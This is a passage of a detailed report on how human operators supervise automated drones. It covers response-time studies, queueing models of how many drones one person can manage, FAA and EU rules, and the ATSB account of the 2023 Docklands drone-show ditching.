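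The last row may be too pessimistic for this encounter, because the double threats in the simulation began with corrective alerts, and pilots might respond faster to two simultaneous warnings. If they took ten seconds over each, they would send the second command after 20 seconds, eight seconds too late to stay well clear but one second before the last chance to avoid a collision.

An operator could therefore often prevent a collision with one aircraft, but a company should not rely on this alone. If no command has arrived 15 seconds into the encounter, a drone that then starts an avoidance manoeuvre by itself would still stay well clear. The operator would have had the full 12 seconds to choose a better response.

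A sudden gust leaves no such choice. Suppose one pushes a hovering drone at 3 m/s towards a wall 12 m away, so that it would hit the wall in four seconds. If detection, alert, command and manoeuvre take one second each, the operator has no time to respond. The pilots' fastest average response, 8.6 seconds for a warning with one drone, is more than twice the total time available. A failsafe that needs only detection and manoeuvre would stop the drone after two seconds, 6 m from the wall.

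Every response in the table is fast enough for the battery event. The danger is that the operator does not notice the problem, and an average of recorded responses leaves out those cases.

### Delay on the command link

The command link delays both the alert to the operator and the command back to the drone. The delay varies, especially on a mobile network, where it depends on reception and how busy the network is. If it were 0.1 seconds each way in good conditions, the operator in the head-on encounter would have 13.8 seconds to stay well clear. If it were two seconds each way in bad conditions, the operator would have 10 seconds, and the average response to a warning would use up all of them.

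A delay also makes the display out of date. If the drone and the other aircraft approach each other at 70 m/s and the data take two seconds to arrive, the two are 140 m closer than the screen shows. An operator who judges by eye how long to wait will wait too long. The same delay hardly matters for the battery event.

Messages can also get lost. In *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator*, Petty and Ghatas describe a NASA ground control station that repeats a command every quarter of a second until the drone acknowledges it, up to four times. If each copy had a 20% chance of getting lost, and the losses were independent, all five copies would be lost about 0.03% of the time. Waiting for the last copy would delay the command by one second.

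Losses are often correlated, though. A drone that passes behind a building may miss all five copies, and then only its lost-link failsafe can act. A repeated command must also do no harm if it arrives twice. "Return" is safe to repeat, but "climb another 10 m" could take the drone 20 m higher.

### Long, quiet shifts

Operators of highly automated drones can wait hours for an alert. In many experiments, vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines within half an hour. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two explanations. Peter Hancock blames dull laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces need not have such displays, so in his view a better display could solve much of the problem. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes a decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns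 an active controller into a monitor. In their view, the operator also needs more to do.

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, measured the decline in 22 US soldiers who were not drone operators. The soldiers sat in a drone simulator and watched a map on a tablet. They pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They did this for two hours with four events a minute and for two hours with 19 a minute.

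With four events a minute, the soldiers responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. With 19 events a minute, accuracy averaged 91% and did not change significantly over time. Across both conditions, the average response time rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds between minutes 30 and 45.

The quarter-second slowdown would hardly affect any of the time budgets above. The rise in wrong or missing responses from 8% to 20% is more serious, because a longer time budget doesn't help if the operator never responds. However, the evidence is not strong. The drop in accuracy was barely statistically significant, and response times did not change significantly when the soldiers repeated the task on another day. The report is also inconsistent about which condition had the slower responses.

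Most operators of automated drones see far fewer than four events a minute. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested a much quieter job, in which the system needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, participants worked four-hour shifts in which they told four simulated drones where to search.

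Participants were distracted for almost half of the time and concentrated less well as the four hours went on, but their reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased. The study therefore does not show that boredom made people slower. The best performer concentrated for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, because he regularly switched his attention back to the drones. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

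Whether such switching is safe depends on how much time the operator has to respond and on how the alerts are delivered. If an operator looks at the screen once a minute, a silent change goes unseen for 30 seconds on average and for up to 60. That would be acceptable for the low battery, which leaves 108 seconds to respond, but not for an approaching aircraft, which leaves 12. How often the operator looks at the screen matters less if the alert makes a sound that can be heard anywhere in the room.

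Extra alerts can also bring an operator's attention back. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had each participant supervise several simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with extra alerts and one without. The results suggest that the alerts help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. A company could therefore adjust the alert rate to each operator.

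Kelley and colleagues tried two other remedies, a second task and a bright light worn on a visor. They found no clear benefit from either, but some groups had only five people, so the test could easily have missed a useful effect.

Fatigue can also change how much operators use the automation's advice. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* reports a 2016 experiment in which 131 people flew a two-hour simulated mission with several drones and a decision aid. Their engagement and performance fell over time. They also relied less on the aid as the mission went on, though the drop was smaller when the aid was reliable. Tired operators may therefore stop using good advice, and do not necessarily accept whatever the automation suggests.

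The NASA simulation by Petty and Ghatas is closer to how small commercial drones are operated. Each participant supervised one simulated eight-rotor drone flying at 150 to 250 feet, in 40-minute scenarios. Onboard software avoided other drones automatically, and participants seldom had to steer. They rated the mental demand at about 4 out of 10, even when one drone had to make an emergency landing and another had to return early.

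In their slides, Petty and Ghatas (2025) suggest that participants may have lacked focus because they had no other tasks and knew the display and scenarios well. The study collected ratings and comments, not response times, so it cannot show whether participants would have been slow in an emergency. Fast response times can also be misleading. Some warnings got in the way of the controls, and participants dismissed them with little time to read them. A computer log would record those clicks as fast responses, although no useful command followed.

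### Help with noticing and deciding

A decision aid can shorten response time by pointing out a problem, proposing an action or preparing the command. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested an aid that does all three. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated small drones that mapped a wildfire. In one scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in another, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones. Each pilot faced both scenarios with and without the aid.

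The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. At a score of 50, it recommended a response, such as returning to base, and selected it in the menu for the affected drones. Pilots could carry out the response, change it or ask why it was recommended. Without the assistant, pilots had to notice the battery or weather information on the screen and find a response in the same menu.

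| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first action | 77.5 s (2 pilots) | 43.0 s (5 pilots) |
| Pilots who acted on the weather problem | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first action | 66.8 s (5 pilots) | 33.5 s (10 pilots) |

The averages understate the benefit because they leave out the pilots who did not respond. In the battery example above, a response after 77.5 seconds would still get the drone home. But eight of the ten pilots never responded, and a drone that relied on them would have been lost unless a failsafe activated.

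Most of the time saved with the assistant came before pilots opened a response in the menu. In the weather scenario, four pilots in each condition looked at a response there before carrying it out. They opened it after an average of 17 seconds with the assistant and 60 seconds without it. They then took another 7.6 seconds to give the command with the assistant and 12.8 seconds without it.

Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. The response times are uncertain because there were so few pilots. But the difference in who acted on the battery problem is hard to explain by chance. Eight pilots acted in only one of the two conditions, and all eight did so with the assistant. If the assistant had no effect, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time.

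An ordinary low-battery alert might have achieved much of the gain, since the comparison was with a display that the pilots had to check for themselves. The scripted recommendations were also suited to the problems, and nine of the ten pilots followed them in both scenarios. Half the pilots carried out the first response without previewing it, which saves time when the advice is good but could be dangerous when it is wrong.

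The pilots in the study by Monk and colleagues wanted similar help for collision avoidance. They asked for the map to switch automatically to the drone in danger, which could save the two or three seconds it took to switch manually. They also wanted the system to load a recommended manoeuvre into the steering panel for them to approve. Monk and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Rorie and Fern as evidence that such preloaded manoeuvres shorten response times. About 70% of the pilots said they would be comfortable with the drone avoiding immediate threats by itself, particularly when they were busy with another emergency.

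An aid can also account for how fast its user is. The search assistant that Barr and colleagues developed uses recorded missions to estimate how long an operator takes over each type of action, then simulates how the mission would continue after that action. The predicted benefit of an action therefore reflects the time it takes. A system could use the same approach to predict when an operator is unlikely to respond in time and a failsafe should act first.

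### Experience and the moment to step in

Faster intervention is not always better, because the automation may solve the problem by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their 27 participants watched a simulated ground robot explore four tunnels and could send it to a new point once in each tunnel. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had moderate experience and five had a lot. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

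Novices intervened earlier than moderately experienced and experienced participants. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or come close to a wall, while the more experienced participants gave it time to recover. The robot explored more with help from experienced or moderately experienced participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

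Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 of 27 participants who rated their confidence, novices gave 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8, and those with intermediate experience only 4.2. The statistical tests on timing seem to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. That would make the differences between groups less certain than the published figures suggest.

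Participants had to decide when to act without an alert, so the study measured judgement more than speed. Most of them, especially the novices, would have preferred the robot to ask for help. Such requests would give new operators a clearer reason to step in and could prevent some needless interventions.

Operators also have less time to wait with a drone than with a ground robot. A stuck ground robot can usually wait, but the drone with the 1,500-second battery from the earlier examples uses 4% of its charge for each minute it hovers. Waiting 20 seconds to see whether the drone finds a way around a crane uses little charge, but waiting that long to see whether it avoids an aircraft uses up all the time it had to stay well clear. Operators therefore need to learn which problems allow them to wait.

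## How many drones one person may supervise, and how many they can

Wing and Flytrex let one person supervise ten or more delivery drones at once, but the basic US rule for small drones allows only one. The FAA grants exceptions to a particular company for a particular kind of flight. The number it accepts may be more or fewer than a person can handle when something goes wrong.

### One drone per person, with exceptions

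FAA rules for small drones, known as Part 107, forbid anyone to steer more than one drone at a time, or to act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. A company can ask the FAA to waive this limit. Light shows depend on such waivers, because one person supervises hundreds of drones flying a programmed pattern.

Large delivery companies usually obtain an air carrier certificate under Part 135 instead, which also covers charter airlines. Saephan and Sadler report in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* that, by November 2024, five US companies had Part 135 approval for deliveries in which pilots supervise several drones beyond visual line of sight. This part of the industry includes Wing, for which Scheff and colleagues give a ratio of 16 drones to one operator, and Flytrex, where Wischnewsky watches ten drones.

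Tempest Droneworx, which develops control software for groups of drones, argues in a report to the FAA that existing technology could make it safe to ease the one-drone limit. In its tests, a single pilot directs several drones much as an air traffic controller directs aircraft. The company would benefit from a looser limit, but the FAA has also proposed loosening it.

That proposal, Part 108, sets no fixed number. A flight coordinator, who watches the drones and intervenes if necessary, could supervise only as many drones as he or she can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions, as Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once. Neither the flight coordinators nor the operations supervisor above them would need a pilot certificate. The company would have to train them, and the Transportation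 Security Administration would check their backgrounds, in some cases with fingerprints.

Permits under Part 108 would also limit the size of a company's fleet, for example to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each for parcel delivery. A company with 100 drones might still employ one flight coordinator or ten. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the proposal inconsistent about supervision. In some cases, such as after the system has passed a validation check, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet.

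The limits described here are those of the August 2025 proposal. The final rule, due by 7 December 2026, has been under White House review since 10 July, Ryan reports. Its wording will matter to companies that already have approval, since they would have to move to Part 108 as their waivers and exemptions expire.

Under official EU guidance, a remote pilot should fly only one drone at a time on low-risk flights, which need no prior permission. A company that wants one person to supervise several drones normally needs authorisation from the national aviation authority, and must submit a risk assessment with its application. Britain kept this system after leaving the EU, and the CAA issues the authorisations.

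A rule that doesn't specify a number makes sense if how many drones one person can supervise depends on how well the drones operate without help. But the company and the regulator then need some way to work out how many one person can supervise safely.

### Fan-out, the simplest estimate

Robotics researchers use a ratio called fan-out to estimate the largest number of drones one person can serve:

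fan-out = t<sub>alone</sub> / t<sub>help</sub> + 1

Here t<sub>alone</sub> is the time a drone can fly before it needs the operator, and t<sub>help</sub> is the time the operator then spends on it. The added 1 stands for the drone the operator is helping while the others fly alone. If each drone can fly alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can serve 20 drones.

Fan-out is sensitive to both times. It falls to ten if gusty weather shortens the time alone to nine minutes, and to about ten if a confusing display doubles the time for help.

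Fan-out is an upper limit that no company should plan to reach. It holds only if the drones need help one at a time, in turn, and the operator works the whole shift without a pause. It also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what a drone has been doing while they were attending to others. In the Cummings and Mitchell model described earlier, lost situation awareness reduced capacity by 36%, which would cut 20 drones to 12 or 13.

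Shively and Sadler's *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* adds a third factor, how requests for help are distributed over time. ("M:N" is industry shorthand for M operators supervising N aircraft.) In their scheme, better automation lengthens the time a drone can fly alone, ready-made responses shorten the time the operator spends helping it, and a display that predicts busy periods helps the operator spread out the work.

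### Waiting for the operator

Because requests come at irregular times, a drone may have to wait even if the operator has plenty of free time over the whole shift. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate the wait.

The simplest model, called M/M/1, has one operator who deals with requests in order of arrival. Requests come at random and independently of each other, and the time for help varies widely around its average. Let N be the number of drones, T the average time between requests from one drone, and s the average time for help. The operator is then busy for a share of the time

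ρ = Ns / T

and a request waits on average

W = sρ / (1 − ρ)

before the operator starts on it. The table uses one minute of help per drone every 20 minutes. Its last two columns compare the wait with two limits from the earlier examples: the 12 seconds an operator had to keep a drone well clear of an approaching aircraft, and the 108 seconds for a low battery.

| Drones | Time the operator is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 12 s | Requests that wait over 108 s |
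|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20 s | 22% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 min | 45% | 20% |
| 14 | 70% | 2 min 20 s | 66% | 41% |
| 16 | 80% | 4 min | 77% | 56% |
| 18 | 90% | 9 min | 88% | 75% |

With ten drones, the operator is free half the time, but nearly half of all requests wait longer than the time available to respond to the approaching aircraft. With 16 drones, the average wait is four times as long. With 20, the fan-out limit, the queue would grow indefinitely.

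These waits are somewhat too long, because requests in the model keep arriving at the same average rate however many drones are already waiting. If a waiting drone cannot make a second request, the average wait falls to about 41 seconds with ten drones and 1 minute 45 seconds with 16. Ruling out second requests is reasonable for a drone waiting in a safe hold, but a drone waiting with a low battery may also run into strong wind and make another request.

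How often the drones request help matters much more than this refinement. If each drone needed a minute of help only once every three hours, the average wait with 16 drones would be six seconds. A ratio such as Wing's is therefore impossible to judge without knowing how often the drones need a person.

Putting urgent requests first also helps. Suppose one request in 20 is urgent and the operator drops routine work to handle it. With ten drones, an urgent request then waits 1.5 seconds on average, because only other urgent requests can delay it. The operator still has to notice it, switch to the right drone and later remember the interrupted task.

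### When many drones need help at once

The model's weakest assumption is that events are independent. A storm front crossing the delivery area on an ordinary afternoon can make all ten drones in the example need help at once. The average drone then waits four and a half minutes and the last one nine, compared with the average of one minute in the table. Each drone needs help for one-twentieth of the time, so if events were independent, the probability of all ten needing it at the same moment would be about one in ten trillion.

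A mobile network failure has a similar effect. The drones lose their links together, and when the network returns, all the postponed requests arrive at once. If a company put the average number of requests from a calm month into the formula, it would assign each person too many drones to supervise during a storm. The proposed Part 108 would require flight coordinators to cope with emergencies too.

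The company can reduce the problem with failsafes and group commands. Failsafes can handle the first minutes without the operator, as long as the drones do not all return to the same place. A group command, such as one that stops all new take-offs, turns ten requests into a single decision. But it only suits drones that need the same response, and two drones in the same storm may need different ones if one is over an open field and the other is just above a customer's garden.

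### Radio calls for 4 to 12 air taxis

In 2025, Saephan and Sadler of NASA's Ames Research Center applied the M/M/1 model to a pilot who supervises several air taxis from the ground. The taxis fly between San José and San Francisco. On a northbound flight, the pilot has to call air traffic controllers seven times, for example to ask permission to enter the airspace around an airport.

The durations of these calls came from an earlier simulation in which 12 licensed pilots managed four or 12 air taxis. Measured from the pilot's first word to the end of the exchange, a call took an average of 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with 12. Saephan and Sadler interpolated the durations for fleet sizes in between, then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size to find how often calls were due.

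| Air taxis | Time the pilot is busy with calls | Average wait | Longest queue, average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 s | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10.4 s | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 29.5 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56.3 s | 5.3 calls |

Increasing the number of aircraft from four to 12 made the average wait almost ten times as long. A taxi that flies at 50 m/s covers 2.8 km in 56 seconds, so it could reach the edge of an airport's airspace before the pilot has asked for permission to enter. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break, while the longest such stretch with four aircraft was 59 seconds.

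Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which operators performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one operator could suitably supervise six to ten air taxis. However, they doubt that the 40–70% range holds for every kind of work. The upper half of the range also includes waits of up to half a minute.

Their figures contain two errors, one that overstates the wait and one that understates it. The formula assumes that some calls are very short and others very long, but the measured calls with 12 aircraft mostly lasted within five seconds of the average. A version of the formula that accounts for this gives a wait of about 31 seconds instead of 56. The model also lets the pilot switch between calls instantly, which Saephan and Sadler call the best case. Small delays matter because the pilot already spends 80% of the time on calls. If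 switching took two seconds, the pilot would be busy 92% of the time, and the original formula would give a wait of almost three minutes.

The simulation also showed that queues depend on when calls arrive as well as on the total amount of work. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, those with the least total work often had longer queues than typical runs, because their calls came in clusters separated by long gaps. A company that looks only at how busy its operators are over a whole shift would miss these queues.

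### From nine delivery drones to 100

Air taxi flights require a conversation with controllers at each airspace boundary, while small delivery drones fly low and mostly rely on software that exchanges flight plans between companies. NASA and Uber studied how many of these drones one person could manage.

Smith, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, showed ten experienced pilots a series of slides about an operator with nine food-delivery drones in San Diego. The first scenario went as planned. In the other three, a battery failed, a sudden airspace closure affected four drones, or both happened. The pilots' estimates of how many drones one person could normally manage ranged from 5 to 20 and averaged 12.8.

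The fourfold range is more informative than the average because it shows how little even experienced pilots agree. The estimate is an informed opinion about a hypothetical job, since the pilots never controlled a drone or felt any time pressure in the study. The researchers led them slowly through each problem and showed them the right response, which Smith and colleagues say probably affected their ratings.

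*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a later simulation in which pilots had to reroute several delivery drones around airspace that had suddenly closed. They did this with and without software that helped to find new routes. With the software, they responded faster, chose more efficient detours and reported a lower workload. Even without it, they nearly always avoided the closed airspace. Hills made the work harder, because pilots often had to send a drone more than one new route when it also needed to change height.

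The pandemic kept the pilots out of the laboratory, so they told a researcher by voice what to enter. This added time to every command, so the response times are a poor guide to how quickly a pilot at the controls would respond. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable because the same delay affected both.

Scheff (2021), in *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)*, tested a NASA display for supervising up to 100 drones. Aviation experts first supervised 12 simulated delivery drones during an airspace closure and then 100 drones, two of which developed faults. They followed individual drones on the map when there were 12, but when there were 100 they largely ignored the drones flying normally and used lists to find the ones with problems. They felt confident that they could handle the events in both scenarios alone, provided the drones were highly automated.

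Confidence is weak evidence of performance, and the test with 100 drones was easy in one respect, because two faults among 100 drones are about as much work as two among 12. At the same failure rate per drone, two faults among 12 drones would mean about 17 among 100. The experts showed how people change their way of working with a large fleet, but not that they could keep up with the number of problems it might produce.

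Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center were much more cautious. Their project, MPATH, studies how people work with automated aircraft. They flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then simulated one person monitoring several. Operators who were shown still pictures of a display with ten aircraft worried about the amount of information. The team concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of a US aerospace society.

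The study supports the conclusion that a display designed for four aircraft does not suit ten, which is narrower than the reading of a consultant who heard the presentation and took it to mean that more than four per person would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone. The experts in Scheff's study had a display with lists of drones and alerts for a large fleet, which may explain part of the difference.

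### Thirty and 76 drones at Wing

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest numbers of drones in a test with working delivery pilots. Oregon State University and Wing had six Wing pilots use the company's own displays, connected to a simulator of the area around Dallas. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions, with about 30 drones in the air at a time in the first and an average of 76 in the second.

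During each hour, one crewed aircraft approached the drones, then two approached in quick succession, and finally the weather turned bad. The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscles. Software used these data to estimate their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 is normal and 60 or above is an overload.

Before the test, the team calculated what to expect, drawing on ASSURE's A26 project, which the FAA funded to find out what one person needs to supervise several drones. ASSURE (2021) built computer models of an operator for tasks in which each drone works by itself, such as delivery, and for tasks in which the drones depend on each other. It then ran many simulations and identified factors that affect performance and that researchers should test with real people.

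With the help of those results, Adams and colleagues assumed that workload w rises with the logarithm of the number of drones n:

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one drone. The reasoning is that people can scan a group of similar objects more efficiently than they could check each one separately. Going from 30 drones to 76 then adds only 17% to the workload, whereas a model in which every drone adds the same amount would more than double it.

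Even this gentle formula overestimated workload. With the extra work for aircraft and weather added, it predicted an average of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload. The measured workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between fleet sizes. A26 and similar models can suggest which factors to test, but they may err in the same way, by predicting that an operator will tire or fall behind when a real one would not.

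Adams and colleagues write that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones are detrimental to a pilot's performance. Six pilots are too few to support that claim. A difference that is not significant in so small a group may still exist, and all six supervised the larger fleet in their second session, when practice could have offset some of the extra work. Wing was a partner in the study and has an interest in high ratios of drones to pilots.

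The test of the pilots' awareness was also lenient. Two of its three questions asked whether the pilots expected to change the system's status or expected its operation to change. The right answer was nearly always "no", so a pilot who had stopped paying attention could have scored well.

The workload figures do not show how slowly the pilots often responded in the weather task. When a line of text changed to report strong wind or low cloud, they were supposed to pause deliveries. They knew roughly when a new report would come, but they often took some time to notice it, and a few had still not paused deliveries more than two minutes later. The cause was probably the silent display more than the number of drones, but a company would need to solve the problem before it relied on pilots to stop 76 drones in bad weather.

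### Fleet size or the work each drone creates

Wing's pilots had a normal workload with 76 delivery drones, but the pilots in NASA's radio study rated theirs close to the top of the scale with 12 air taxis and much lower with four. They often used the wrong call sign or spoke on the wrong frequency. Typed messages did not help significantly, whether they replaced the radio or supplemented it. Pilots responded faster by voice but made the most errors that way.

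The two results fit a NASA working group's view that workload depends much more on how many exceptions need a person than on the number of aircraft. With 12 air taxis, a call was due about every 17 seconds. Wing's pilots had no such calls to make, and during the test they also didn't have their usual conversations with launch-site staff. When the weather changed, one action paused deliveries for the whole fleet.

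This does not prove that communication, rather than fleet size, raises workload, because in the radio study every additional aircraft brought its own calls. The studies also measured workload differently, one with questionnaires and the other mainly with body sensors, and the Wing pilots knew their system from daily work. To separate the two causes, a study would have to keep the fleet at 12 while varying the number of calls, then keep the calls constant while increasing the fleet, which neither study did.

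Other evidence still suggests that interventions are the main cause. *Drones for disaster response*, an article from Oregon State University, describes a simulation in which pilots supervised four aircraft successfully even in complex situations. They did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. The fleet stayed the same size, so the extra work alone made the difference. In the NASA simulation by Monk and colleagues, slow responses also occurred mostly when two drones were in danger at the same time.

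At the other extreme, Oregon State University reports field tests at military training sites in which one trained commander deployed a swarm of 100 or more robots. The commander chose from a set of prepared plans and made small adjustments, without steering individual robots. Commanding the whole group takes the same effort for ten robots as for 100, but each faulty robot needs separate attention, and faults become more common as the group grows.

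Fleet size therefore matters mainly through the work that each drone adds. If every drone needs radio calls, approvals or frequent corrections, capacity is low and falls almost in proportion to that work. If the drones rarely need a person, one operator may be able to supervise dozens in normal conditions. The limit then depends on the busiest few minutes, when several drones need help at once. A regulator could ask a company for the number of interventions per flight hour, the time each one takes and the largest number that have occurred at once. These figures would be a better guide to safety than the number of drones per operator.

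### Several operators sharing a fleet

In Smith and colleagues' study, several pilots hoped they could pass drones to a colleague if the work became too much. Queueing theory supports the idea. Suppose two operators each have ten drones that need a minute of help every 20 minutes. If they work separately, a drone waits one minute on average. If either can help any of the 20 drones, the average wait is

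W = sρ² / (1 − ρ²)

which gives 20 seconds, because a drone has to wait only when both operators are busy. With 16 drones each, sharing reduces the average wait from 4 minutes to 1 minute 47 seconds.

The benefit of sharing drones depends on how quickly an operator can help an unfamiliar one. If finding out what has happened adds 20 seconds to each intervention, the average wait for the 20 shared drones rises to 64 seconds, slightly longer than without sharing. With 32 drones, the two operators would have more work than they could ever finish. A company can avoid most of this delay by giving each operator a fixed group of drones and letting a colleague help only when that operator is busy.

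Sharing also makes it less clear who should respond. If both operators see the same alert, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The ground control station should immediately assign each alert to one operator, show both who has it, and pass it to the other if the first has not started on it within a set time.

Operators can work from separate sites. Petty and Ghatas describe a NASA simulation that can include seven vehicles and several control facilities. If a power cut stops work at one site, operators at another could take over its drones, provided they have the command links and know which flights are under way. Separate sites give much less protection from a storm over the delivery area, because it affects both sites' drones at once and leaves neither site free to help the other.

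## Accidents in which operators had to intervene

Pilots in simulator studies expect trouble and have usually practised for it. In a real accident, the operator may not expect trouble, and the alerts may be much worse than those in a laboratory. Investigators have reconstructed a few civil drone accidents in enough detail to show how much time the operators had and how they used it.

### Docklands: 500 drones in strong wind

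On 14 July 2023, Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones from a wharf at Docklands in Melbourne for a light show over the harbour. Each drone weighed 725 g and followed its own timed route, at times only about 1.5 m from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for detecting each other, so avoiding collisions depended on each one keeping to its route and timing. Their manufacturer, Damoda, specified a wind limit of 8 m/s.

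The remote pilot in command worked at the ground control station with a copilot. The timeline below comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), which draws on a recording of the station's screen and the crew's voices.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, and a ten-second countdown starts |
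| 18:30:36 | The pilot sees drones circling instead of hovering steadily |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors, 15 seconds after take-off |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot calls out more than 50 drones out of position |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
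| 18:31:36 | The copilot says to pause the show |
| 18:31:43 | A first hold command fails because the pilot has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches all connected drones |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station loses its links to almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone gets back to the wharf |

In all, 427 drones ended up in the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them. Nobody was hurt.

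The crew noticed the errors within seconds, but the first effective command came 68 seconds after the errors appeared. For about the first 56 seconds, nobody suggested pausing the show. The failed hold command accounts for only five seconds of the delay.

The swarm left for the show area 31 seconds after the first errors. Pilots in NASA's simulation took 18 seconds on average to respond to a corrective alert. A response that fast at Docklands would have come while the drones were still above the wharf, but NASA's pilots knew exactly what each alert required them to do.

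The delay mattered because the wind was much stronger over the harbour. The wind speed was 8.3 m/s as the drones moved out, and 40 seconds later it was 18.5 m/s, so the hold command arrived when the wind was near its strongest. An order to land before the swarm left would probably have saved many drones, though some would still have collided because 123 were already out of position.

### Why the Docklands crew did not stop the show

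The software calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speeds and showed it in the top right corner of the screen throughout. The reading passed the limit within half a minute of the launch command, but the software raised no alert, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the reading existed. Both said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had seen it.

The ATSB lists the missing alert as a factor that increased risk but not as a cause. It reasons that an alert would have had to draw the crew's attention to both a reading they did not know about and the exceeded limit, and that nobody can tell whether it would have. This seems too cautious, because a message such as "wind above limit" would have made sense even to someone who had never noticed the reading.

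The alerts that did appear were also misleading. The station showed "out of position" errors in blue, its lowest category, which meant the pilot was supposed to monitor them and step in only if a drone kept moving farther from its planned position. This procedure is reasonable for one stray drone, but when 85 drones go astray together, the most likely explanation is a common cause such as wind. The station listed the errors drone by drone, and the crew did not connect them to a common cause.

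The crew did not know about the wind reading because they had no formal training on the software version that introduced it. Damoda had added the reading in version 3, which the company received in April 2023. The company's pilots explored the new version by themselves, and at least one of them found the reading, but nobody checked whether the others had. Under the company's rules, a pilot could have flown for up to two years before a proficiency check covered the new software.

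The pilot was also overloaded before the launch. The mast of a moored boat stood in the swarm's path, so the pilot had to move the whole show, which the pilot had never done before. A colleague who was supposed to help by phone called back eight minutes late. Moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five. The pilot also dealt with the client and the support crew, partly because the copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months.

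During this time the crew neglected the wind. Their last measurement, taken on the ground at 18:17, was 14 knots, or about 7 m/s. By the one-seventh rule, 7 m/s at head height corresponds to about 12.6 m/s at 120 m, well above the drones' limit. The rule is unreliable near buildings, but the pilot suspected the same thing and pointed out that they had measured the wind only at ground level. The copilot replied that they just had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock.

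That reply carried extra weight because the copilot, as the company's chief remote pilot, was senior to the pilot. There was also pressure to launch because the harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, the company's new chief executive had come to watch, and the company had never cancelled a show because of wind. When the copilot read out the last question on the checklist, about the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified", and the drones took off a minute later.

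Before take-off, the crew could have stopped the show without losing any drones. They could also have sent up one drone to measure the wind at show height. The company's wind plan allowed this, but the plan was in an appendix to the event documents, and the crew's checklists did not mention it.

Once the drones were in the strong wind, no failsafe could have saved most of them. Holding position requires motors that can overcome the wind, but the flight logs recorded motors at full throttle and drones tilted by up to 53°. Returning the whole swarm at once would probably have caused more collisions. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, which triggers a return and then stops the motors if the drone stays outside.

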